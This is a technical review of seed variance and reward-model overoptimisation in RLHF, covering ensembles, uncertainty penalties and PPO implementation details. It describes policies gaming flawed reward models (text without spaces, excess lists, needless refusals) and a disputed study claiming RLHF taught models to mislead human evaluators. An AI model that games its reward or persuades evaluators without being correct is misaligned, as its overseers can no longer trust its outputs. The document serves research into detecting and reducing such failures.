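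Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size and training data. They found weak evidence for this using best-of-1,000 sampling. However, most points in that comparison are averages over several seeds, so it doesn't show whether two individual seeds with the same loss are equally robust. There is reason to doubt it, because Huang and colleagues' 1B reward models had nearly identical validation accuracies but produced different policies.

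Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter proxy, and saw similar results when they repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from PPO, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The experiments compared only two policy sizes, so they could easily have missed a trend. Still, they suggest that if size protected Huang and colleagues' 6.9B runs, the larger reward models probably helped more than the larger policies.

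To study the KL penalty, Gao and colleagues trained 1.2B policies against a 1.2B proxy with several penalty coefficients. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, but at any given KL the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore affected quality much as stopping training early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that these results may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

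If the result holds more widely, a stronger penalty can stop a run from going too far but can't improve a bad curve. Suppose a developer tunes the penalty so that training settles at 20 nats. This is ideal for the reward model with β = 0.4, but with β = 0.5 the trusted score peaks at 7.4 nats and then falls. A penalty tuned on one seed's reward model may therefore be too weak for another's.

### Repeated rounds of training with eight seeds

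Gao and colleagues don't break down their PPO results by seed, so their curves are of little use for judging seed variance. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, also used a gold reward model, and ran all but one of their settings with eight seeds. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which tests groups of reward models, uses a gold reward model too. Wolf and colleagues also repeated the whole process four times, each time collecting new preferences on the latest policy's responses, training a new reward model and running PPO again. The new comparisons should cover the kinds of text that the previous reward model had scored wrongly.

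The policies had 410 million parameters, the proxies 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. Each round used preferences on 1,000 instructions and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues scored the policy on 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps. Running all four rounds for one seed took about 35 hours on a single GPU, so eight seeds of one setting need about 280 GPU-hours, even with models this small. These times include preference collection, reward-model training and PPO, so the seeds appear to vary all three, starting from a shared SFT model.

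The KL penalty coefficient was 0.0001, one five-hundredth of Huang and colleagues' value, and the policies moved far from the initial policy. In the first round, the average gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. This figure is not directly comparable with the 50 and 85 nats of the failed 1B summarisers, because responses could be up to 256 tokens long instead of 53. A KL of 200 nats may therefore involve a smaller change per token.

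Later rounds did better when Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from the SFT model each time. The best approach also trained each new reward model on the preferences from every previous round and the current one. It kept the gold score positive even at high KL, although the gains became small after three rounds. Gao and colleagues had used their curve to estimate that covering a total distance d in k equal rounds would raise the final gold score by βd log k. Their estimate assumes that α and β stay the same and that each round adds to the distance already covered. Restarting from the SFT model breaks the second assumption, so the two results don't directly conflict.

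Policies that continued from the previous round's final weights did much worse, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from a weighted average of the last round's initial and final weights. Average quality then improved from round to round, but the strongly overoptimised seeds never recovered. Here too, 160-million-parameter proxies consistently gave better results than 70-million-parameter ones.

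For seed variance, the strongly overoptimised seeds are the most interesting result, because other runs of the same recipe did not overoptimise as strongly. Wolf and colleagues plot every seed separately and highlight those that never recovered. They don't quantify the spread between seeds or count the failures, so their experiment shows that outlier runs occur but not how often.

### What averaging by KL can hide

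For their main curves, Wolf and colleagues pooled the checkpoints from all seeds, binned them by KL, and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the gold score in each bin. The curves show how quality depends on KL, but they can make the training recipe look more consistent than it is.

Grouping by KL removes differences in how far the runs went in KL. Suppose two runs follow the illustrative curve with β = 0.4 exactly, but one ends at 20 nats and the other at 85. Their final gold scores are 1.79 and 1.03, even though their scores are almost identical in every bucket they share. The standard deviation within a bucket therefore measures how much the curves differ, but not how much the final KL differs. Both differences affect the gold score a developer gets by deploying the final checkpoint.

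The buckets may also contain different runs. If only two of eight seeds go beyond 150 nats, the right-hand end of the curve is based on only those two. A fall there could mean that every run would get worse at that distance, or that the two runs that went that far were the worst ones. A run that stays near one KL for longer also contributes more checkpoints to that bucket, so a bucket can hold far more points than independent runs.

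The mean can also be far from the score of every run. If six seeds in a bucket score +1 and two score −3, the mean is zero. The standard deviation of about 1.8 shows that the scores are spread out, but not that the runs have split into a good group and a bad one. Plotting a separate line for each seed makes the split obvious.

Averaging over responses can also hide problems. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the proxy and gold scores as well as their means. The distributions diverged again at high KL in every round, including later rounds, when the mean scores had moved closer together.

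### Rising reward and falling quality in 2026

Overoptimisation also occurs in larger models than the small ones in these experiments. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images and refuse dangerous requests. They used GRPO and two other algorithms instead of PPO, and the rewards for this task came from hand-written rules, not a learned reward model. A 235-billion-parameter model that wasn't used in training for this task judged the responses.

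The simplest reward gave 3 points for refusing a risky request and took away 3 for answering it. For a harmless request, it gave 1.5 points for answering and took away 1.5 for refusing. An unsure policy therefore earns more on average by refusing whenever the chance of risk is above one third. In the main training set, 36 per cent of requests were risky, so a policy that couldn't tell risky requests from harmless ones would score highest by refusing everything. A deduction of 0.01 points per word further favoured short refusals.

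The 2B model's reward rose throughout training while its judged quality fell to 0.98 points below the SFT model's on a ten-point scale. The judge classed 42.6 per cent of its responses as reward hacking, a category that included needless refusals and generic answers. Reward hacking was even more common among the responses that earned more reward than the SFT model's.

Larger models did better under the same reward but still exploited it. The judge classed 18.3 per cent of the 32B model's responses as hacking and 54.9 per cent as worse than the SFT model's. Yao and colleagues then changed the scoring to give credit for using words from a reference answer and to stop favouring refusals in ambiguous cases. Average quality rose at every model size, by 0.22 points at 32B, although 26.4 per cent of the 32B model's responses still got worse.

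Yao and colleagues report no repeated seeds, which limits the finer comparisons. The main test set has 320 questions, so each hacking rate has a standard error of two to three percentage points even without seed variance. The drop from 42.6 per cent at 2B to 18.3 per cent at 32B is far larger than this error. However, the difference between 19.1 per cent at 8B and 18.3 per cent at 32B is smaller than the error, and a second seed could well reverse it.

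## Experiments that change only the reward model's seed

A failed run may have a worse gold-reward curve than other runs of its recipe because of its reward model's seed. Researchers can test this by training several reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, changing only the seed. These models often have nearly equal validation accuracy but give different responses the highest score, and the differences seem to grow as PPO moves the policy's responses away from the reward models' training data. Combining several models' scores into one limits overoptimisation but doesn't remove the errors that all the models share.

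### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified when it produces models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but differ on unfamiliar data. The training of Huang and colleagues' 1B reward models may be an example, since their validation accuracy was stable.

A toy reward model shows how this can happen. Suppose the score of a summary is

r = w₁a + w₂s

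where a measures how accurate the summary is and s is the share of its spaces that are missing. If every summary in the comparisons has normal spacing, s is always zero and the loss doesn't depend on w₂. Training then adjusts w₁ but leaves w₂ at its random starting value. Two seeds can produce models that agree on every normally spaced pair, while one rewards missing spaces and the other penalises them.

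A real network has no separate weight for spacing, but the training comparisons also leave its scores for unusual text partly undetermined. Validation pairs resemble the training pairs, so they don't test what the training pairs leave undetermined. PPO can produce text where s is not zero, and the difference between the two models then affects training.

### Twenty-five reward models of each size

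The most detailed test comes from Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. The pretraining seed controlled the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds on the same human comparisons, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The table shows their results for summaries of Reddit posts, where each reward model picked the best of 16 candidates.

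| | 220M | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy (%) | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 71.4 ± 0.8 |
| Same choice, same pretraining seed (%) | 69.5 | 65.1 | 56.7 |
| Same choice, different pretraining seed (%) | 44.7 | 39.4 | 40.0 |

The standard deviations in accuracy are below one percentage point, yet in best-of-16 sampling, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time, both on summaries and on assistant replies in a dialogue. Random choice would give 6 per cent agreement, so the models still agree much more often than chance. Best-of-16 sampling involves no reinforcement learning, so these disagreements come from the reward models alone.

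Larger reward models were more accurate but didn't agree with each other more. Agreement between models with the same pretraining seed fell as size increased. Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxies are safer to optimise therefore doesn't imply that the seed matters less for larger models.

Some disagreements are harmless, since two candidates may be equally good. To measure how much the disagreements matter, Eisenstein and colleagues had other reward models score the winners. With 3B models and 64 candidates, the model that chose the winner scored it 2.88 on average, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. The same winners averaged 2.63 under models that shared its pretraining seed and 2.35 under models with other pretraining seeds. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one reward model and its pretraining, and testing only with models from the same pretraining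 would have missed more than half of that quarter.

The team also tracked the disagreement during PPO. Every 2,000 steps they sampled five summaries per post from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them, using Spearman's rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation). The correlation fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty, and it was lower between models with different pretraining seeds. They show these correlations only in a plot. Part of the fall may instead come from PPO making the five summaries more alike, because small differences between reward models can reorder summaries with close scores.

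### How a disagreement produces two policies

In this example, two reward models, A and B, differ only in their seed. The SFT model can write three kinds of summary for one post.

| Summary | Probability under SFT model | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Accurate, without spaces | 0.000001 | −1 | 2 |

Both models prefer the accurate summary to the vague one, so they get the same validation accuracy unless the validation data contain run-together text. With β = 0.05, the policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies each SFT probability by e^(20r) and rescales the results to add up to one.

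Under A, nearly all the probability goes to the accurate summary. The KL is about 1.2 nats and the penalised reward is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. Under B, the probability of the run-together summary relative to the accurate one rises by a factor of e²⁰, so despite its tiny starting probability it ends up about 1,600 times as likely. The KL is 13.8 nats and the penalised reward is 2 − 0.69 = 1.31. The useless policy therefore finishes with the higher penalised reward, as in Huang and colleagues' failed runs.

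PPO can't jump to this policy, because a fully run-together summary would appear only about once in a run of one million summaries. It can get there gradually if partly run-together summaries also score well. Suppose one summary in 100 has a single missing space, or about five in a batch of 512. If B scores these 0.1 points higher than similar summaries with normal spacing, they tend to have a positive advantage, and PPO makes missing spaces slightly more common. Later batches then contain summaries with two or three missing spaces, which score higher still. If A scores the same summaries 0.1 points lower, PPO makes missing spaces rarer, and the policy soon stops producing them.

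The outcome under B also depends on chance in the PPO stage. If the early summaries with missing spaces happen to be poor in other ways, they may have negative advantages, and the style may die out.

### Ensembles of reward models

If different seeds produce different errors, a developer can train several reward models and combine their scores. Such a group is an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested three ways of combining k scores in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*:

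- Mean: R = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
- Worst case: R = min Rᵢ
- Uncertainty-penalised: R = mean(Rᵢ) − λ·Var(Rᵢ)

Suppose four reward models give a strange response 0 and the fifth gives it 5, while all five give an ordinary response 0.8. The strange response has a mean score of 1 and a worst-case score of 0. Its variance is 4, so its uncertainty-penalised score with λ = 0.5 is −1. The ordinary response scores 0.8 by all three rules, so it ranks below the strange response by the mean but above it by the other two.

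These rules work only if the reward models' raw scores are comparable. The pairwise loss doesn't fix a zero point, so each reward model may have a different one for each prompt. Taking the minimum could then just select the model with the lowest zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Coste and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter policies and used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, trained on the same data with different seeds. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25 per cent of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

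Their individual proxies are direct evidence that the seed has an effect. When they optimised each of five 44-million-parameter proxies separately by best-of-n sampling, some led to overoptimisation and others did not. The proxy with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while some with lower losses did. Choosing the seed with the best validation score, as Stiennon and colleagues did, would have been a poor safeguard here.

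With PPO and no KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-penalised ensembles reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

Disagreement within the ensemble helps explain the difference. With flipped labels, the variance between the five scores rose to about 2.5 times its starting value when PPO maximised their mean, but to only about 1.2 times under the uncertainty penalty. The policy trained on the mean apparently moved towards responses that a few ensemble members overrated.

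### How much ensembles narrow the spread between runs

Average quality can improve without a reduction in seed variance. Coste and colleagues compared PPO policies by their gold scores on each prompt. With flipped labels, the policy trained with an uncertainty-penalised ensemble beat policies trained on single reward models 63.0 per cent of the time. After averaging over three PPO seeds, the standard deviation of this win rate across the five single models was 3.1 points. If one of the five models had consistently led to useless text, the win rate against its policies would have been close to 100 per cent and the standard deviation much larger. The reward model's seed therefore made a moderate difference in this experiment, much smaller than the split between Huang and colleagues' 1B runs.

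These figures describe the spread between single reward models. Measuring the spread between ensembles would require training several ensembles of five, each with new seeds, and running PPO on each. The main PPO comparison repeats only the PPO stage, with three seeds, and most of the other PPO plots use one seed because the team had seen little variance.

The gold model also misses some errors. One published prompt asks for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model keeps repeating that the airport is a "major hub". The uncertainty-penalised policy's answer is less repetitive, but it puts the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is roughly 13 miles south.

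Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons instead of labels from a gold model and got less encouraging results. They compared single reward models with two kinds of five-member ensemble, whose members differed either in the fine-tuning seed alone or in the pretraining seed. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same comparisons, scored the final summaries. The table shows its average scores for policies trained with the mean reward and their weakest KL penalty, 0.01.

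| Reward model size | Single model | Ensemble, fine-tuning seeds | Ensemble, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770M | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3B | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

Both kinds of ensemble helped at every size, but at 220M even the ensemble with different pretraining seeds overoptimised. Its policy scored −0.34 with a penalty of 0.03 and fell to −0.82 when the penalty was weaker. At 3B the two kinds of ensemble did equally well by this measure. One possible reason is that models with the same pretraining seed disagreed more as size increased. In the best-of-16 test they chose different summaries about 31 per cent of the time at 220M and about 43 per cent at 3B. The results give one average per setting and no spread between PPO runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

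An ensemble may not need many sources of randomness for its members to differ. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured seed variance in pretrained language models, with five models for each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Varying either source alone also gave most of the benefit of an ensemble. Reward models start from pretrained weights, so the proportions may differ for them.

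### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can only detect an error on which its members disagree. Suppose each member's error has variance σ², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their mean score is then

σ² ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/k )

If the members' errors are independent, averaging five members cuts the error variance to a fifth. If the errors have correlation ρ = 0.5, averaging five cuts it only to 0.6σ², and no number of members can bring it below 0.5σ². An overestimate common to all members is worse. If every member overrates long answers by one point, the mean and the minimum are both one point too high, and the error doesn't show up in the variance across members.

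Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind. About 8 per cent of the assistant replies in their human comparisons contained a list, and preferred and rejected replies differed little. After PPO, three of the five policies trained on single reward models used lists in roughly half their replies, as did the policy trained on the ensemble. On Reddit posts, the ensemble's policy doubled the length of its summaries and copied passages twice as long from the post. On news articles, policies trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which give fewer opportunities for mistakes.

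They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for familiar responses near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Using different pretraining seeds makes the members' errors less similar, but they all still learn from the same kind of text and the same comparisons. In Huang and colleagues' 1B runs, an ensemble of the four reward models might have helped if only two of them overrated text without spaces. If all four did, and only two policies happened to learn to write that way, the ensemble would have been just as easy to exploit.

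### Weight averaging and cheaper ensembles

Running five reward models during PPO takes about five times the memory and compute of one. Averaging the models' weights after training avoids this by leaving a single model to run. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes merging parts of a reward model into one, cites earlier work in which averaged weights gave more reliable scores on unfamiliar data. Researchers have generally averaged models that share a pretrained starting point, so the method misses the diversity that comes from different pretraining seeds.

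Wolf and colleagues tested both methods with eight seeds in their repeated rounds of RLHF. They combined the reward models from successive rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging either scores or weights gave little or no improvement over using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, the ensembles that used the mean or lowest score improved greatly and came close to the best method, which was pooling the preferences from all rounds. After four rounds, some overoptimisation remained under every method. The combined models came from different rounds and so differed in training data as well as seed, which means these results don't show what averaging over seeds alone would do.

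Ensemble members can also share most of their weights to save memory. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built ensembles of three from a 7-billion-parameter model. Each member had its own reward head and, in one version, its own adapter. They repeated PPO five times per method, and the ensembles had consistently higher win rates than a single reward model. On a test of multi-turn conversation, the version with adapters scored 4.35 and the version with only separate heads 4.20, each with a reported uncertainty of about 0.1, so their order could easily change. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean reward worked about as well as using the mean alone.

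It is also possible to estimate uncertainty from one reward model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the vector e that enters the reward head for a given response. They compare it with the vectors eᵢ from the training comparisons:

U = b √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e ), where M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

Here b sets the scale, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps M invertible. In one dimension with λ = 1, a feature that appeared at strength 1 in 9,999 training responses has an uncertainty of 0.01b, while a feature that never appeared has an uncertainty of b. The estimate therefore grows with distance from the training data, even where an ensemble's members would agree. It may still be low for responses with excessive lists, though, because lists are common in the comparisons.

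### Eighty PPO runs with an uncertainty penalty

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan's *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) has the largest set of repeated PPO runs. They first trained one 2-billion-parameter reward model, then froze everything below its reward head and trained ten heads in parallel. For the preferred responses in four benchmark sets, the variance between the ten scores averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about two points. The gap between preferred and rejected responses also varied, so the heads differed by more than a constant. Training lasted only half a pass over the data, so some of this disagreement may reflect unfinished training.

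They then trained 160 policies from GPT-2, a small language model released in 2019, using the average of the ten heads as the reward. Half the runs used ordinary PPO. In the other half, the KL penalty for each response was proportional to the variance between the heads, so the penalty for moving towards a response was larger when its scores varied more. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the results.

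The two groups had similar mean scores, 0.31 for ordinary PPO and 0.34 with the variance penalty, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The variance between runs fell from 0.076 to 0.012. The failure rate, the share of policies that scored below the starting model, fell from 29 per cent to 5 per cent. A study that reported only the mean would have missed these improvements.

All 160 runs used the same ten heads, so the spread between them comes from the PPO stage and does not measure how much results would vary with a new set of reward models. The comparison also changes both the form and the strength of the penalty. In the algorithm as published, ordinary PPO has a KL coefficient of 1, while the variances that replace that coefficient were mostly above 3. A stronger penalty would keep policies closer to the starting model and to one another, so ordinary PPO with a coefficient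 of 3 or 4 would be a useful control.

In other tests, Banerjee and colleagues asked a language model for a range of scores, treated the midpoint as the true reward and drew rewards at random from the range. The failure rate for Mistral 7B fell from 36 to 7 per cent with ranges from Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only from 48 to 41 per cent with ranges from Gemini 1.5 Flash. The random errors average out to zero, so these tests don't include the shared errors that ensembles can't correct.

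Choosing between ensembles also requires repeated runs. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model for mathematics with GRPO on a fixed ensemble of five reward functions, changing only the training seed. The three runs had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.795, 0.789 and 0.771. With the default seed, this ensemble led the next best by 0.006, a quarter of the range across its three seeds. Its lead over the basic reward functions, which scored 0.609, was far too large for this variation to explain.

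## Experiments that keep the reward fixed and repeat the reinforcement learning

PPO runs that share a reward model can still end differently, because each run samples its own responses and trains on them. To measure this part of seed variance, researchers keep the starting model and the reward fixed and repeat only the reinforcement learning. Few have done this for PPO with a learned reward. In Banerjee and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, which all used the same ten reward heads, 29 per cent of the ordinary PPO policies finished below the starting model. Coste and colleagues, however, saw little variance between PPO seeds. Most of the remaining evidence comes from simulated robots, rewards based on automatic checks, and random rewards, so it only partly applies to PPO-based RLHF.

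### Simulated robots

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated two-legged runner ten times with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two average curves looked like the results of different algorithms. A t-test averaged over all of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

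Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and in about six of these the groups should differ significantly at the 5 per cent level by chance. A single division therefore shows that an average of five runs can mislead, but not how often it does. The warning mattered at the time because published comparisons often averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few of a larger number, as Henderson and colleagues point out.

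Seed variance also depended heavily on the task. With PPO, the runner's average score was 3,043 (95 per cent confidence interval 1,920 to 4,165), while a one-legged hopping robot averaged 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847). The first interval extends about 37 per cent either side of its average and the second about 5 per cent, so a PPO user can't apply a seed variance figure from one task to another.

A high variance doesn't have to mean that every run is erratic. If a fraction f of runs fail and score Δ lower than the rest, and the variance within each group is σ², the total variance is

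σ² + f(1 − f)Δ²

Suppose 90 per cent of a recipe's runs have win rates near 60 per cent and the other 10 per cent fail, with win rates near 15 per cent. If the standard deviation within each group is two points, the total variance is 4 within the groups plus 182 between them, which gives an overall standard deviation of about 13.6 points. The failures account for 98 per cent of the variance, so preventing them would reduce it far more than smoothing out the ordinary differences between runs.

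Unlike language models in RLHF, simulated robots start with random policy weights and are rewarded for the actual goal of the task, so a bad run has usually failed to learn. These experiments are good evidence about the statistics of small numbers of runs, but weak evidence about how often a language model will learn to exploit a flawed reward.

### How a chance discovery grows

Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference between runs into a large one because the policy produces its own training data. Consider a toy model in which a policy chooses between whole responses, and each response has a logit that the softmax function converts into a probability. When the policy samples a response with advantage A, a simple policy-gradient update raises that response's logit by about ηA, where η is the learning rate. A rare response then becomes about e^(ηA) times as likely. If the policy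 doesn't sample the response, its logit barely changes.

Averaged over many runs, a response with a small probability p gains ηAp per sample, so its probability grows as

dp/dn = ηAp²

where n counts the sampled responses. Starting from p₀, the response becomes common after about 1/(ηAp₀) samples. With ηA = 1 and a starting probability of one in a million, this takes about a million samples. A run that happens to sample the response at the very start makes it 2.7 times as likely and cuts the remaining wait to about 370,000 samples. Most of the wait comes while the response is rare, and that is also when luck has the most influence.

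An even simpler toy model treats discovery as all or nothing. Let q be the probability that any one response contains an exploit, meaning something that the reward model overrates. If q stays constant until the first discovery, and one discovery is enough for PPO to make the exploit common, the share of runs that find it is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−qN)

where N is the number of responses in a run. The table gives the result for the one million responses in Huang and colleagues' runs, and for a shorter run of 350,000, about three passes over the same posts.

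| Probability per response | Found in 350,000 responses | Found in 1,000,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3% | 10% |
| 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 22% | 50% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 30% | 63% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65% | 95% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 97% | over 99.9% |

Runs with different seeds have clearly different outcomes only when q is close to 1/N. If an exploit is much more common than that, nearly every run finds it, and if it is much rarer, almost none do. When q is 7 × 10⁻⁷, four runs would split two and two about 38 per cent of the time, so a split like the one at 1B could occur even if all four runs had the same reward model and starting policy.

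The percentages depend strongly on the assumption that one discovery is enough. If PPO needed three discoveries to learn the exploit, only 8 per cent of million-response runs would make three at q = 10⁻⁶, instead of the 63 per cent that make at least one. The real q also changes during training, because related behaviour such as dropping a single space can become common first.

Sampling settings also affect q. Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the second probability falls to about 0.00005. A lower temperature therefore makes unusual text much rarer in training, which may prevent an exploit from appearing at all, or may leave to chance a discovery that would otherwise have been certain.

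### The case for RLHF as a low-variance setting

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that fine-tuning a strong language model is much more stable than training a robot from random weights. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model gives most of its probability to a few tokens at each step, so they expect few destructively large updates. If they are right, much of PPO's machinery is unnecessary for RLHF, because it is there to prevent such updates.

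Their first test varied how PPO estimates the advantage. Most implementations use a parameter λ to combine the response's final reward with the value model's predictions along the way. At λ = 1, the estimate compares the final reward with the value model's current prediction, and at λ = 0 it replaces the final reward with the value model's prediction one token later. Lower values make the estimate vary less between samples, but they also build the value model's errors into the update. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, the reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0, so the reduction in variance didn't make up for the added error.

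They also removed clipping and found no meaningful change in the reward curves, whereas removing it had severely hurt performance in Schulman and colleagues' robotics tests. When clipping was on, it affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average. In their main comparisons, vanilla policy gradient, a much older and simpler algorithm, beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate. It estimates the advantage as PPO does at λ = 1.

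These results are good evidence that typical updates are stable, but they don't rule out rare failures. Ahmadian and colleagues discuss the variance of the gradient estimate within a run, not the variance in quality between finished runs. An exploit with a probability of 10⁻⁶ and an advantage of 5 adds only 10⁻⁶ × 25 = 0.000025 to the variance of the advantages. If the advantages of ordinary responses have a variance of about 1, that increase is too small to notice, but the exploit could still determine how the run ends.

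An average clipping rate can hide such an event too. A batch of 512 responses with 35 tokens each has about 18,000 tokens, so a clipping rate of 5 per cent could mean that every token in about 25 responses was clipped. Clipping also works on each token separately. If the 40 tokens of a strange summary each become 20 per cent more likely, the whole summary becomes 1.2⁴⁰, or about 1,470, times as likely before clipping removes the incentive to go further. Reward curves don't reliably reveal the problem either, since an overoptimised run can have the best curve.

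A strong starting model may even increase the role of luck, because it concentrates probability on a few tokens and so makes strange text rarer. This could lower q to around 1/N for an exploit that every run would otherwise have found, so that only some seeds find it. If q was already near 1/N, the exploit could drop out of reach. But failures occurred with GPT-2 and Pythia 1B, both weak models, and Huang and colleagues report none with their larger ones. The low-variance argument may therefore hold better for strong models, but four runs per size are too few to confirm it.

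### PPO details that affect stability

Some of PPO's implementation choices affect how easily a run goes wrong. Huang and colleagues describe more than 20 such choices in their pipeline and give reasons for each. For most of them, they explain why the choice should keep a run stable but don't measure its effect on the failure rate.

Dropout is the simplest case because it distorts PPO's probability ratios. Every ratio should be exactly 1 on the first pass over a batch, but dropout randomly shifts the log-probabilities, and an increase of 0.19 is enough to push a token's ratio above the clipping limit of 1.2. This noise also makes the KL penalty unreliable, because the penalty depends on log-probabilities too.

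The value model's starting weights matter because its predictions enter nearly every advantage. These runs used λ = 0.95, so for a token 40 places before the end, the final reward gets only about 13 per cent of the weight and the value model's later predictions get the rest. Random starting weights would make the first updates almost meaningless. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting the value model from the reward model's weights improved these updates and reduced drift.

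Even so, a copy of the reward model predicts the final score poorly at first, because its outputs before the end-of-text marker are almost always negative. In one published example, the output is −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the marker, so the first prediction is more than five points too low. PPO has to correct these errors while it trains the policy.

The fixed score of −1 for a response without the end-of-text marker keeps meaningless scores out of training, but it creates a small loophole. For a post by someone with feelings for a friend, the 6.9B reward model scored the human summary −1.66 and the 1B SFT model's summary −3.42, so a summary with no end marker would have scored higher than either. The loophole did not become a problem here, since the final policies reliably ended their summaries.

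A related mistake is to also use the end marker for padding. Supervised training then ignores the marker, and the model never learns to stop. PPO would start with most responses at the fixed score of −1, which gives it little to learn from.

Whitening means rescaling a batch of numbers to a standard deviation of one. PPO implementations usually whiten the advantages and also shift their mean to zero. This removes errors that affect all the advantages equally, including much of the value model's initial underestimation, and keeps the size of updates from depending on the reward model's scale. However, it can magnify the advantage of a rare exploit. Suppose one response in a batch of 512 exploits the reward model and has an advantage of 5, while the others average zero. If the others have a standard deviation of 1, whitening changes the 5 to about 4.9. If the policy has become more uniform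 and their standard deviation is only 0.2, the 5 becomes about 16.8. PPO would then reinforce the same exploit much more strongly late in training than early on.

Some implementations whiten the rewards too, without shifting their mean. Huang and colleagues found that policies trained this way wrote shorter summaries and did worse in the judge's comparisons. A team that copies a published recipe's other settings but not this one could therefore get a different result for a reason unrelated to the seed.

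### Code faults that affect every run

Differences in code can be larger than differences between seeds. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on the same simulated runner with networks of the same shape. The average scores over five seeds were 1,939, 834 and 205. Running many seeds of only one implementation could still have led to the wrong conclusion about the algorithm.

The same problem is central to a dispute over *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans Via RLHF*, which Wen and colleagues published at ICLR 2025. They reported that ordinary RLHF made models better at persuading human evaluators without making their answers more accurate. In one task, the model read a long story, answered a two-option question and argued for its choice. Other papers cited the result as a natural case of a model learning to mislead people.

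Researchers who later re-ran the code found that the program cut each story to 482 tokens, although the model could take 4,096. For most questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could only score how convincing an argument sounded. Training under these conditions could make the policy's arguments more convincing but could not make its answers correct more often.

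The first reruns reproduced the published pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. Each trained policy chose the same letter for about 98 per cent of questions, A for some policies and B for others. The SFT model had already chosen B 88.5 per cent of the time. Because this behaviour recurred in run after run, more seeds would have made the published result look more reliable without exposing the fault.

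The researchers then used a model with a longer context, gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and let the policy reason before answering. Reward and accuracy rose together. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they cut the stories again and kept the other changes. Accuracy dropped sharply, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Missing text therefore explains much of the low accuracy. The change of model or the added reasoning may also have helped to remove that pattern.

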